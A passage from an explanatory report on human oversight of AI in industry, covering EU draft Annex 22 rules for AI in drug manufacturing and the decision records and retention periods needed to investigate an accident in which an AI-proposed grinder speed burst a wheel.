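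National Law Review also advises employers to let people, not AI, make the final decision to stop or restart work. This makes sense for restarting, but it can only apply to stopping when the decision can wait. A wheel running above its rated speed, for example, has to slow down before a person has time to decide.

### AI in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers in the EU may soon have more specific guidance in Annex 22, which was published as a draft for consultation in July 2025. In critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. That could include a model that sets a drying temperature, but not a language model that writes the drying recipe. Language models could be used in less critical work if a qualified person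 takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

This exclusion may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), and the text was under revision in February 2026. Responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, and EMA was still considering them when it held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July. Pharmaceutical Online's 17 November newsletter, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), still calls the annex a draft.

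*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that even if the ban were lifted, language models would struggle to meet the draft's other requirements. For example, a manufacturer would have to prove that its test data was independent of the training data, which is hard when nobody outside the AI company knows what the model was trained on. The model's stated reasons may also be explanations it produced after reaching its answer, and its confidence scores do not measure whether an answer is true.

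Requiring identical outputs makes a model easier to test, but doesn't make the outputs correct. An unchanging model with the wrong deposition rate would have made the X-ray mirrors too thick every time. A qualified person who has to approve language-model outputs all day may also end up blamed for errors they had little chance of catching, unless the company gives them time and independent measurements to check the outputs.

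### The decision record

Someone who investigates the shattered wheel needs to reconstruct what happened between the AI system's proposal and the burst. Five records are enough to do most of it:

| Record | What it should contain for the grinder | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 5,000 rpm, the AI system's version, and the input "wheel: 200 mm" | Whether the AI system had the wrong data |
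| Limit in force | 4,770 rpm, the version of the list, who entered the number and when | Whether the limit matched the wheel |
| Response | Warning, clamp or refusal, with the exact message | What the operator could have known |
| Executed command | The speed the controller received and the speed the spindle reached | Which number broke the wheel |
| Approval | Who confirmed it, when, and how many warnings that person had already had that shift | Whether the approval was a real check |

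If nobody approved the command, the record should contain "none", because an empty field could also mean that the data is missing. The measured speed matters because the machine may not have done what the controller commanded, as happened with the valve at Three Mile Island.

Recording the number of earlier warnings protects the operator. A log with only a name and a time makes the operator look like the sole cause. If it also shows 600 earlier warnings in that shift, the investigator has a reason to look at the person who designed the warnings.

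All the records need a shared identifier and timestamps from synchronised clocks. If the validation computer's clock is 40 seconds ahead of the controller's, the log may show the operator confirming a speed after the wheel had burst. The identifier matters because different companies often hold different parts of the evidence. The AI supplier may know which version of the model wrote the proposal, while only the factory knows what ran. Their contract should give each access to the other's records after an accident.

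Deciding how long to keep the records is harder, because the legal minimum is too short. The Machinery Regulation's one-year rule covers decisions by safety software, and a separate five-year rule covers logs of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale. Neither rule clearly covers a proposal that ordinary validation code checked. Under European Union law, an injured person has three years to start a product liability claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone injured in March 2028 could sue in early 2031, two years after a record kept for only one year had been deleted. The right to claim usually ends ten years after the product went on the market.

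Storage is rarely a good reason to delete the records early. At 500 bytes per record and one setpoint every 5 seconds, ten years of decisions for one machine take up about 32 gigabytes. EU data protection law does not allow companies to keep personal data, including names, longer than they need it. A factory can store the names separately and delete them sooner, except for batches or shifts in which something went wrong.

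A company might decide it is safer to record less, because a detailed log can prove the company's own mistake. The presumption for withheld evidence covers only evidence the defendant has, so a log that never existed may not trigger it. But the court can still presume a defect on other grounds, and the company would then have no log to rebut it with. For example, if the AI system's supplier had warned the factory to enter the new wheel size and the factory had ignored the warning, the supplier would need the log to show this.
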